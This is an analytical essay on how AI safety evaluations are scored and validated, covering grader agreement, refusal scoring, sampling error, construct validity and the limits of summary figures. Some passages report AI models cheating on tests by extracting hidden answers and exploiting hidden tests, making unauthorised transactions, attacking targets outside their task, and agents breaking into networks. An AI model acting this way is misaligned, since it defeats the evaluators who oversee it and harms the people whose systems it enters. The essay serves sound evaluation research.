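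Testers can check an automated grader by having people mark some of the same replies. Raw agreement isn't enough, though. Two graders who each marked 99% of replies as refusals at random, without reading them, would agree 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, for two fixed graders:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

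The two random graders would have a kappa of zero.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban picked the papers for their prominence and relevance, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, for scores that determine deployment or go into regulatory reports.

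Caban also argues that errors compound from one stage to the next. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when someone generates the tasks, 80% when software simulates the user, and 75% at grading, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% remains. He presents this as a rule of thumb. The practical meaning of "70% valid" is unclear, but he is right to warn against judging an evaluation by its best stage.

### Refusals and cheating

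When a model refuses a question in a capability test, the testers don't learn whether it knew the answer. They can count the refusal as a failure, leave the question out, or count it as a success. OpenAI reports a raw score that counts refusals as failures and an adjusted score that counts them as successes.

On the 60 questions about weapons know-how, the raw score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers. The adjusted score of 90.00% is 54, so Astra must have fully or partly declined to answer 16. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own tests. If OpenAI had done the same, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86.4%.

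The adjusted score is an upper bound, because Astra would probably have got some of the 16 wrong. An upper bound is the cautious choice for a dangerous capability, since counting refusals as failures would make a model look less knowledgeable whenever its developer trained it to refuse more. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted biology scores to safety training rather than to greater ability. The gap between the two scores shows how many questions the model declined.

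Cheating causes a similar problem. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in another it used exploits in its trial submissions to expose the hidden tests.

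METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software skills it didn't show, although finding the exploit is a skill too. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this capable.

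According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change an estimate in that range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

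### What the logs contain

A list of passes and failures wouldn't have shown that Sol was cheating. Someone has to read the logs to find that out, because they record each step an agent took, the tools it used and the responses it got. Kirgis and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to look up bookings in a database and follow the airline's written policy.

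The researchers had results for 13 models and counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in all five attempts. This is a strict measure because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 90% of the time on each one would succeed in all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Researchers looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, or that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones. AI graders read the logs of the suspect tasks, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the supposedly correct answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the models' average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

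Those averages imply that models passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks. But the researchers started from suspicious failures, so they were likely to find errors that lower scores and miss errors that raise them. Some errors do raise scores. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

Logs can also show differences between models with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 valid tasks in which a simulated airline customer keeps pushing for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar.

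OpenAI found a fault in one of its biology tests in the same way. The model had to pick the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told that only one does. In the transcripts, some interim versions of the model worked out that there was only one correct answer because a label in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test.

There are too many logs for people to read, so researchers use AI graders, which can make the errors described above. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can check a sample of the grader's decisions. That seems right for conspicuous behaviour, such as deleting a database, but less convincing for subtle questions, such as whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

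### Averages and thresholds

An average score doesn't show how failure rates differ between kinds of request. Suppose testers send two models 100 requests in each of ten categories. One model fails 5% of the requests in every category. The other fails 50% of the requests about biological weapons and none of the rest. Both models fail 50 of the 1,000 requests and score 95%.

The score also depends on how testers weight different groups of requests. If Model A fails 9 of 900 ordinary requests (1%) and 21 of 100 requests about hacking (21%), the pooled failure rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If the testers average the two percentages instead, it is 11%. OpenAI uses the second method for some of its cybersecurity tests, giving each source of test cases equal weight.

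An average can hide differences between types of misaligned outcome. In simulated workplaces, Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4% without OpenAI's default instructions about when to ask the user for approval and 3.0% with them, but the rate at which it leaked data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Sol's overall rate without the instructions was 18.8%, which combined a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions with a 0.4% rate of getting around restrictions.

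Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold, which may also be uncertain. In one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the threshold is 36.4%, the score that marks the top fifth of human experts. OpenAI derived it from only 12 people, so two or three of them largely determine its value. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes, so the threshold would have to be much higher to change the outcome. For most of the tests for its highest biological tier, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting these thresholds is difficult.

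OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk after it exceeded the thresholds in three of four tests. On the fourth, it scored 41.36%, or 45.37% after the adjustment, against a threshold of 54%. The rating doesn't show these results, or that OpenAI suspects two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative.

### Sampling error

Even if the testers made every choice well, another set of prompts from the same pool would give a slightly different score. For *n* independent questions and an observed pass rate *p*, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

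SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model passes 900 of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, in this case from 88.1% to 91.9%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions from the same pool, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

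This uncertainty makes any pass mark unreliable for services close to it. With a mark of 90% on 1,000 questions, as in China, a service whose true rate is 88% passes about 3% of the time. One at 90% passes about half the time, and one at 92% about 99% of the time. A provider just below the mark could therefore pass by repeating the test with fresh samples and reporting only the best result.

Chance affects the results of small tests much more. In a test OpenAI wrote to measure escape from restricted software environments, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets. The system card reports this as 45.5%, but the formula gives an interval from about 25% to 66%. Sol broke through one target, and the difference between the two models is still too large to attribute to chance.

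A confidence interval covers only random variation from sampling. It doesn't account for grader errors, poorly chosen prompts or a disputed rule about refusals. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for Sol doesn't contain either of METR's other two estimates.

### Related questions and comparisons between models

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, but testers often write several versions of each one. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, uses 600 requests derived from 60 originals. If a model handles one version badly, it will probably handle the others badly too, so the 600 results contain less information than 600 unrelated ones.

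Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction for this into the field. It enlarges the standard error according to how strongly results within the same group move together. For groups of equal size *m* with correlation *r* between results in a group, the correction is approximately

corrected SE = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose a model passes 90% of 600 requests, which consist of ten versions each of 60 questions. Treating the requests as independent gives a margin of ±2.4 points. If all ten versions of a question always had the same result, *r* would be 1 and the margin would be √10 = 3.2 times as wide, or ±7.6 points, because the testers would effectively have asked only 60 questions. A difference this large is realistic, since *evalci* (2026), a paper describing free software for such calculations, reports that proper standard errors can be more than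 three times the usual ones.

Repeated attempts at one task cause the same problem. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave models 15 tasks with five attempts each. The researchers calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeping all five attempts at each task together. Treating the attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. OpenAI's system card includes a test with 400 questions and three sampled answers to each. Its error bars would be too narrow if the company treated the 1,200 answers as independent.

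Officials who apply the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule have to compare two models on the same questions. The usual intervals can be too cautious for this comparison. Suppose an old model answers 38% of 1,000 biology questions correctly and a new one answers 40%. Each score has a margin of about ±3 points, so the intervals overlap and the difference looks like chance.

But both models answered the same questions, so the testers can compare them question by question. Suppose the new model alone was right on 40 questions, the old model alone on 20, and they had the same result on the other 940. The standard error of the difference is then

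SE = √(variance of the differences/*n*) = √(0.0596/1,000) = 0.0077.

The difference is therefore 2 points with a margin of 1.5, so the new model is probably more capable. An official needs the results for each question to do this calculation, because the two percentages aren't enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two AI models, using a statistical model that also accounts for groups of related questions.

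### When a test finds no failures

If a model passes all 1,000 questions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is obviously wrong. The better method is to ask how high the true failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the failure rate. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

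No failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million similar uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at a security company, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, is strong evidence for the lower rate because it is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%.

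The same clean result is very weak evidence for a harmful-answer rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A single harmful answer would be stronger evidence, since it would be about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. At rates around one in 100,000, a benchmark of this size provides almost no evidence of safety. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

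Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence with fewer attempts. In a hypothetical example of Kaur's, a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Its failure to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a rate of 0.1%. But if the red team also breaks 85% of safe models, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. Testers rarely know the real rates, so a developer that cites a red team's failure should explain how the same team did against models with known weaknesses.

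*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that regulators should rely on limits of this kind, because the EU's AI Act sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. Its proposal, which borrows from aircraft certification, is to use statistical tools to calculate an upper bound on a system's failure rate. An auditor could check the bound without access to the model's internals. The bound depends on the inputs the testers sampled, so it can't cover attacks they didn't think of.

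### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can't run billions of tests before release, but they can use smaller tests to estimate the risk of rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it did. This probability is often small but above zero, even for requests the model nearly always refuses. They then use the ten highest probabilities in the test to predict the highest probabilities among a much larger number of requests.

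Suppose the most dangerous request in a hundred has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a 1% chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2. The method assumes that it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests. The most dangerous request in 10,000 would then have an exponent of size 1.33, or a 4.6% chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 would have one of size 0.89, or a 13% chance. A developer could forecast these risks after a thousand requests, even if none of them had yet produced a harmful answer.

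The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

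A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the ten requests that determine the forecast might be unusual. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword rather than judging complete answers. Their method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test. They modelled attackers who don't adapt, whereas a real attacker would study each refusal and change the next request.

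## Whether a score measures the risk it names

In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias in AI models, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both errors the same way. More questions of this kind would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't show whether the score measures bias or reasoning.

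This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept that its users say it measures.

### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied their methods to computer systems. For a safety test, the procedure has four steps.

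1. State the concept, for example an AI agent's tendency to exceed its authority.
2. Define it in observable terms. The agent exceeds its authority if it uses an account or a computer that its instructions put off limits.
3. Choose the instrument, such as 500 simulated office tasks that each contain a forbidden shortcut, and a grader that reads the logs.
4. Test the link between the resulting numbers and the concept.

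Each of the first three steps involves assumptions. For instance, the definition in step 2 excludes an agent that stays within its permitted systems but lies to its supervisor about what it did there.

A measurement combines three quantities:

measured value = true value + bias + random error.

Averaging many measurements shrinks the random error but leaves the bias unchanged. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. Errors from a ruler tend to cancel out, but on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, men more so. An average over a million profiles would be precise but too high.

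A poorly chosen stand-in for a concept can do more damage than errors in the score itself. Some American health-care programmes give extra help to patients with complex needs, and many of the models that select these patients use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have picked the wrong people. A refusal rate is a similar stand-in when a developer uses it to measure the harm a model prevents.

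Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that it stays the same when what it measures hasn't changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. AI tests have this problem too. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and another benchmark, SafetyBench, three times in each of four settings. In the least consistent case, the model's answers varied for 21% of the questions.

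Many people who build benchmarks skip the fourth step. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even the designers' suggestion that their benchmark better reflected users' intentions. To compare models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

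These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. The review covers published research benchmarks, so developers' in-house tests could be better or worse.

### What the tests leave out

A test has content validity if it covers every important part of the concept and nothing irrelevant. Multiple-choice questions about computer security, for example, cover some of the knowledge that a cyberattack requires, but not the work of finding a flaw in an unfamiliar network or trying something else when the first attack fails.

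*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68%) consist of single exchanges, in which the model receives one message and replies once. In 170 (81%), the designers had chosen both the risks and the prompts in advance, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. Pass rates were the main or only result in 166 (79%). Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

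A test that uses only single exchanges can miss an attacker who spreads a harmful goal over several messages that each look innocent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that the attacker can use each refusal as a hint about what to ask next. If a model has a memory, false or malicious content that enters it in one conversation can also affect a later one. Model A could refuse 99% of harmful requests in a single-exchange test and still give most of the same information to someone who asked for it in pieces. The paper presents no new measurements, so it shows how a test might miss a failure but not how often this happens.

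### The claim about 195,000 questions

Writers often illustrate coverage gaps with a single striking number. Caban, for example, writes that an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development "across the entire public benchmark corpus". The analysis comes from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025). Caban added the word "public" to the paper's phrase "the entire benchmark corpus", which referred only to the six benchmarks chosen for the study.

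| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects, with exam-style questions | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common-sense reasoning | 10,962 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 kinds of task that models found difficult | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to draw out false answers | 790 |

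Prandi and colleagues took five of these six benchmarks from the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam because it was newer. They left out benchmarks that test only coding or mathematics. None of the six tests an agent in a simulated environment, and none was built to measure dangerous capabilities. The six don't include SecureBio's biological tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic had used and which the researchers listed in their own survey of developers' reports.

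An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted every question by the capabilities and propensities named in the EU's Code of Practice. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions (kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). It found 31 questions on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none on the three subjects that Caban lists.

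The zeros are believable, but they are also expected from this selection, since a set of exam questions is unlikely to include a test of self-replication. The analysis therefore supports Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that popular public benchmarks aren't enough on their own to show that a developer has assessed its systemic risks. It doesn't show that no tests for these risks exist. The researchers acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of escape from restricted software environments.

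Prandi and colleagues assign 171,846 questions, or 88.2% of the questions in their analysis, to the risk of harmful manipulation. Only 642 of these concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the others are included because they concern false statements or social bias, and any factual question can count as a test of false statements because the model might get it wrong. A developer could therefore truthfully report testing its model on 100,000 questions "relevant to manipulation" without having tested whether the model can manipulate anyone.

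### Whether tests of the same thing agree

Two tests of the same concept should give similar results (convergent validity). If two tests of refusal rank the same models very differently, at least one may be measuring something else. A test's results should also not track another concept more closely than the two concepts are related (discriminant validity). If a test of honesty ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does, it may be measuring general ability.

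Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for both problems by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, all of which use single exchanges. They discarded four benchmarks that barely distinguished between models and four whose results depended too much on the format of the answer. They grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

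ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks the same models 2, 1, 4, 3. Every difference is one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one refusal benchmark could be near the bottom of another. An official therefore can't assume that two developers' refusal rates are comparable when they come from different benchmarks.

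Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The researchers tested whether one ability per model could predict its answers on a pair of benchmarks, or whether each benchmark needed its own. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 for same-label pairs of capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for same-label pairs of safety benchmarks.

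The disagreement could arise even if the safety benchmarks are well made, because refusing to help with a bomb and refusing to write an insult may be separate tendencies. Desai and colleagues warn that many safety concepts could have several dimensions. If refusal does, a single figure for it combines separate tendencies, and a reader needs the results for each.

BBQ showed poor discriminant validity. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. Another bias test asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race and gender. A model with more information about real inequality may show a bigger gap between groups and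 so may get a worse score.

Benchmarks that shared a format, such as free-text answers marked by an AI grader, tended to agree with one another. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Two refusal tests might therefore agree mainly because both use an AI grader.

Tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) did much better. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as expected if the two kinds of test measure opposite errors. Using separate abilities improved predictions for these pairs by 0.062, more than for any other combination of concepts. OR-Bench, one of the over-refusal tests, also fitted its own label better than the labels "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension".

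### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues ranked models by a general capability score and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues report that the study found strong correlations for many of the benchmarks. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements that come from a larger or more capable model as progress in safety.

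The 2026 results partly confirm this. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another. But the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so safety scores don't always rise with capability. Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability, which could account for some of the patterns they found.

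A safety score can correlate with capability for a good reason. A model needs medical knowledge to recognise that a suggested dose is dangerous, so a more capable model might be safer in this respect. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer credits the whole improvement to its safety work. Suppose that among earlier models, each 5-point gain in capability came with a 2-point gain on a safety benchmark. A new model is 10 points more capable and scores 5 points higher on safety. The earlier pattern predicts 4 of those points, which leaves 1 to attribute to better safety training.

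### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts relevant outcomes that weren't part of the test. For a safety score, the obvious outcome is how the model behaves once people are using it.

Testers usually reach a model through a programming interface (API), while most of the public uses a chat window. When Encarnación and colleagues compared the two with web search turned off, GPT-5.3 Instant was less accurate in the chat window on both benchmarks. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it made the chat window more accurate than the API. The model also often declined a question in one setting and answered it in another. The study covers one model and two benchmarks, but many system cards don't specify which of these settings a score comes from.

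Simulated users cause further errors. Caban cites an experiment with a retail customer-service benchmark, in which agents' success rates changed by up to 9 points depending on which AI model played the customer. Compared with tests with real people, the simulations underestimated the agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones.

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't give the number of failures, because some requests are far more common than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

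estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests gives an estimated 1.1 self-harm failures and 6.9 hate or toxicity failures per 100,000 requests. The failure rate for hate or toxicity is about twice the rate for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high. The calculation assumes that the model fails to refuse real requests as often as test requests, and it doesn't account for how serious each failure is.

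The number of users matters too. In a test by Yu and colleagues on suicide attempts among American teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. ChatGPT is much more popular with this group, so the researchers estimate 46,200 inadequate conversations a month for Sol and 2,300 for Sonnet. These rough estimates rest on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help.

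### Test scores and the incidents of summer 2026

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 were unauthorised actions in the real world, so one can ask whether published scores gave any warning of them.

Refusal rates, which appear in most system cards, have little bearing on this. They measure how a model responds to harmful requests from users, but these agents were working on tasks that their developers had set. Capability scores can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether it will do so without permission.

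The time horizon in METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol measures capability, but the report also describes Sol's cheating, which is more relevant to the summer's incidents because it also involved a model getting around a barrier. A reader who saw only the time horizon would have missed this. Even so, the cheating was far from enough to forecast that an agent would break into a real company, and METR's findings about Sol don't automatically apply to the other models involved that summer.

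OpenAI's test with easy targets planted outside the assigned task is a closer match, since Sol attacked them in more than half of cases at its highest reasoning effort. But OpenAI published this result in September, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, so it can't count as a prediction of what happened in the summer.

The incidents don't show that the earlier tests failed, either. A rare failure may not appear in 1,000 test runs but still occur several times in the next 100,000. The agents in the incidents may also have had different tools, permissions or safeguards from those in the published tests, and a model may act differently if it detects a test.

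To measure predictive validity properly, developers would have to publish a score first and then count unauthorised actions per 10,000 agent tasks, for several models under similar conditions. A score might rank the models correctly and still be badly wrong about the rate, for example by predicting one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks when the real rate is one in 500. That score would be good enough for choosing the safer of two models, but not for deciding whether either was safe to release.

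### What an imperfect test can still do

For some decisions, a test doesn't need to measure the whole risk. If it overstates every model's safety by 5 points, the error cancels out when an official subtracts one score from another, and the ranking is correct. But the error has to be the same for every model, and on BBQ it probably isn't, because a model that reasons better will gain points regardless of its social biases.

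Comparing a model with its own earlier version is often safer. If Model A refused 99% of requests about weapons in March and refuses 90% of the same requests after an update in April, something has changed for the worse. The drop would be worth investigating even if nobody knew how closely the requests resembled those of real attackers. Testers have to keep the settings fixed, since turning on web search can change a score by several points even when the model is the same.

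A test can also rule out a capability if it measures something that the capability requires. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon only if it could correct mistakes in basic laboratory work. If the model still can't correct simple mistakes after thorough elicitation, it is very unlikely to be able to help. Success on the same test would show much less, because making a weapon also requires materials and skill, and involves many other steps.

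Cheap tests are useful for deciding where to spend money on better ones. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, recommends a tiered approach in which only models that pass a capability threshold go through the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cheap test flags 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 safe ones. Evaluators then have to examine 27 models closely instead of 100, but they miss one dangerous model. To find it, they would have to run the expensive evaluation on some of the 73 models the cheap test cleared. If they pick 10 of those at random, they have about a 14% chance of finding it.

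## What officials gain and lose by using summaries

Suppose a Model Report is based on 50,000 transcripts and an official needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Officials therefore have to work from summaries. Governments relied on summaries of taxpayers, soldiers and trees long before AI, and historians and social scientists have studied the effects.

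### Scientific forestry

Legibility is the simplification of a complex thing into standard records that an outside authority can read and act on. The political scientist James C. Scott introduces the idea in *Seeing Like a State* (1998, reissued in 2020) through the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Their rulers wanted to know how much revenue the timber would bring in each year, and officials feared a shortage of wood. The old method of dividing a forest into equal plots and cutting one a year gave poor forecasts, because plots of the same size held very different amounts of valuable timber.

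Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried counting trees instead. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using five colours for five sizes of tree. Then they subtracted the nails they had left from the number they started with. If they started with 1,000 red nails and finished with 620, the plot held 380 trees of the size marked in red. Mathematicians later calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. At 1.2 cubic metres per tree, for example, those 380 trees would yield 456 cubic metres, and foresters could scale the result up to the whole forest.

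With tables like these, a chief forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of a forest from his office. The tables covered only commercial wood and left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark that went into medicines, the grazing, and nearly all the plants, insects and birds.

Foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to Norway spruce alone, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The new forest was much easier to count and manage, and it reversed the decline in the wood supply. This success lasted for a generation of trees, which could take 80 years to mature.

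The second generation of spruces grew badly, and one estimate Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent. The first generation had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest, and the foresters had removed the dead wood and much of the animal life that helped to renew it. Pests also spread easily among trees of a single species. Leaving things out of the tables eventually reduced the timber yield, which the tables were meant to measure.

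### How far the comparison with AI goes

Grading transcripts with labels such as "refusal" makes it possible to count thousands of replies, but it discards the model's reasoning and any sign that it nearly answered. Developers also train their models on the kinds of behaviour they later report. A model trained to refuse single harmful requests may improve on that measure while getting no better, or even worse, at something nobody measures.

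The comparison with the forest fails because nobody, not even the developer, knows a model's internals as well as peasants knew the forest. Peasants grazed animals and gathered food there, so they knew what was missing from the tables, and an official could have asked them or gone to look. Better consultation wouldn't fill the gap in knowledge about internals, which would require new research. Scott's respect for local knowledge applies more easily to a model's behaviour, since heavy users and red teams may notice habits that don't show up in a score.

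In other ways, a model is easier to study than a forest. Nobody could regrow the old forest to find out what had gone wrong, but testers can copy a model exactly, send it the same request a thousand times, and go back to an old version if the developer has kept it.

### Why officials prefer figures to judgement

Scott's foresters wanted figures to help them manage forests. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, an article that draws on his book *Trust in Numbers*, Porter (1996) argues that people also rely on figures when others distrust their judgement. A secure elite can use its own discretion, but a weaker profession, or an agency with powerful rivals, has to show that it followed a rule.

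Porter gives the example of leading American accountants, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone were often misleading and that investors needed an expert's interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. A company's printed accounts therefore usually come without the auditor's opinion of whether the business is sound, even though accounts can be legal and still thoroughly misleading.

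An official who judges a model unsafe after reading its transcripts is in a similar position. The developer has more staff, more data and good lawyers. The official can defend "it scored 88% and the pass mark is 90%" much more easily than "the transcripts worried me", even if the transcripts are the better evidence. If Porter is right, regulators will rely on scores most where their own position is weakest, and the scores may not be most accurate in those cases.

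Following a rule still requires judgement. Porter points out that accountants' work looks like routine calculation but involves many judgements. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, finds something similar in OpenAI's risk tiers, where a "High" rating looks like a measurement but is partly a committee's opinion.

### Putting different things on one scale

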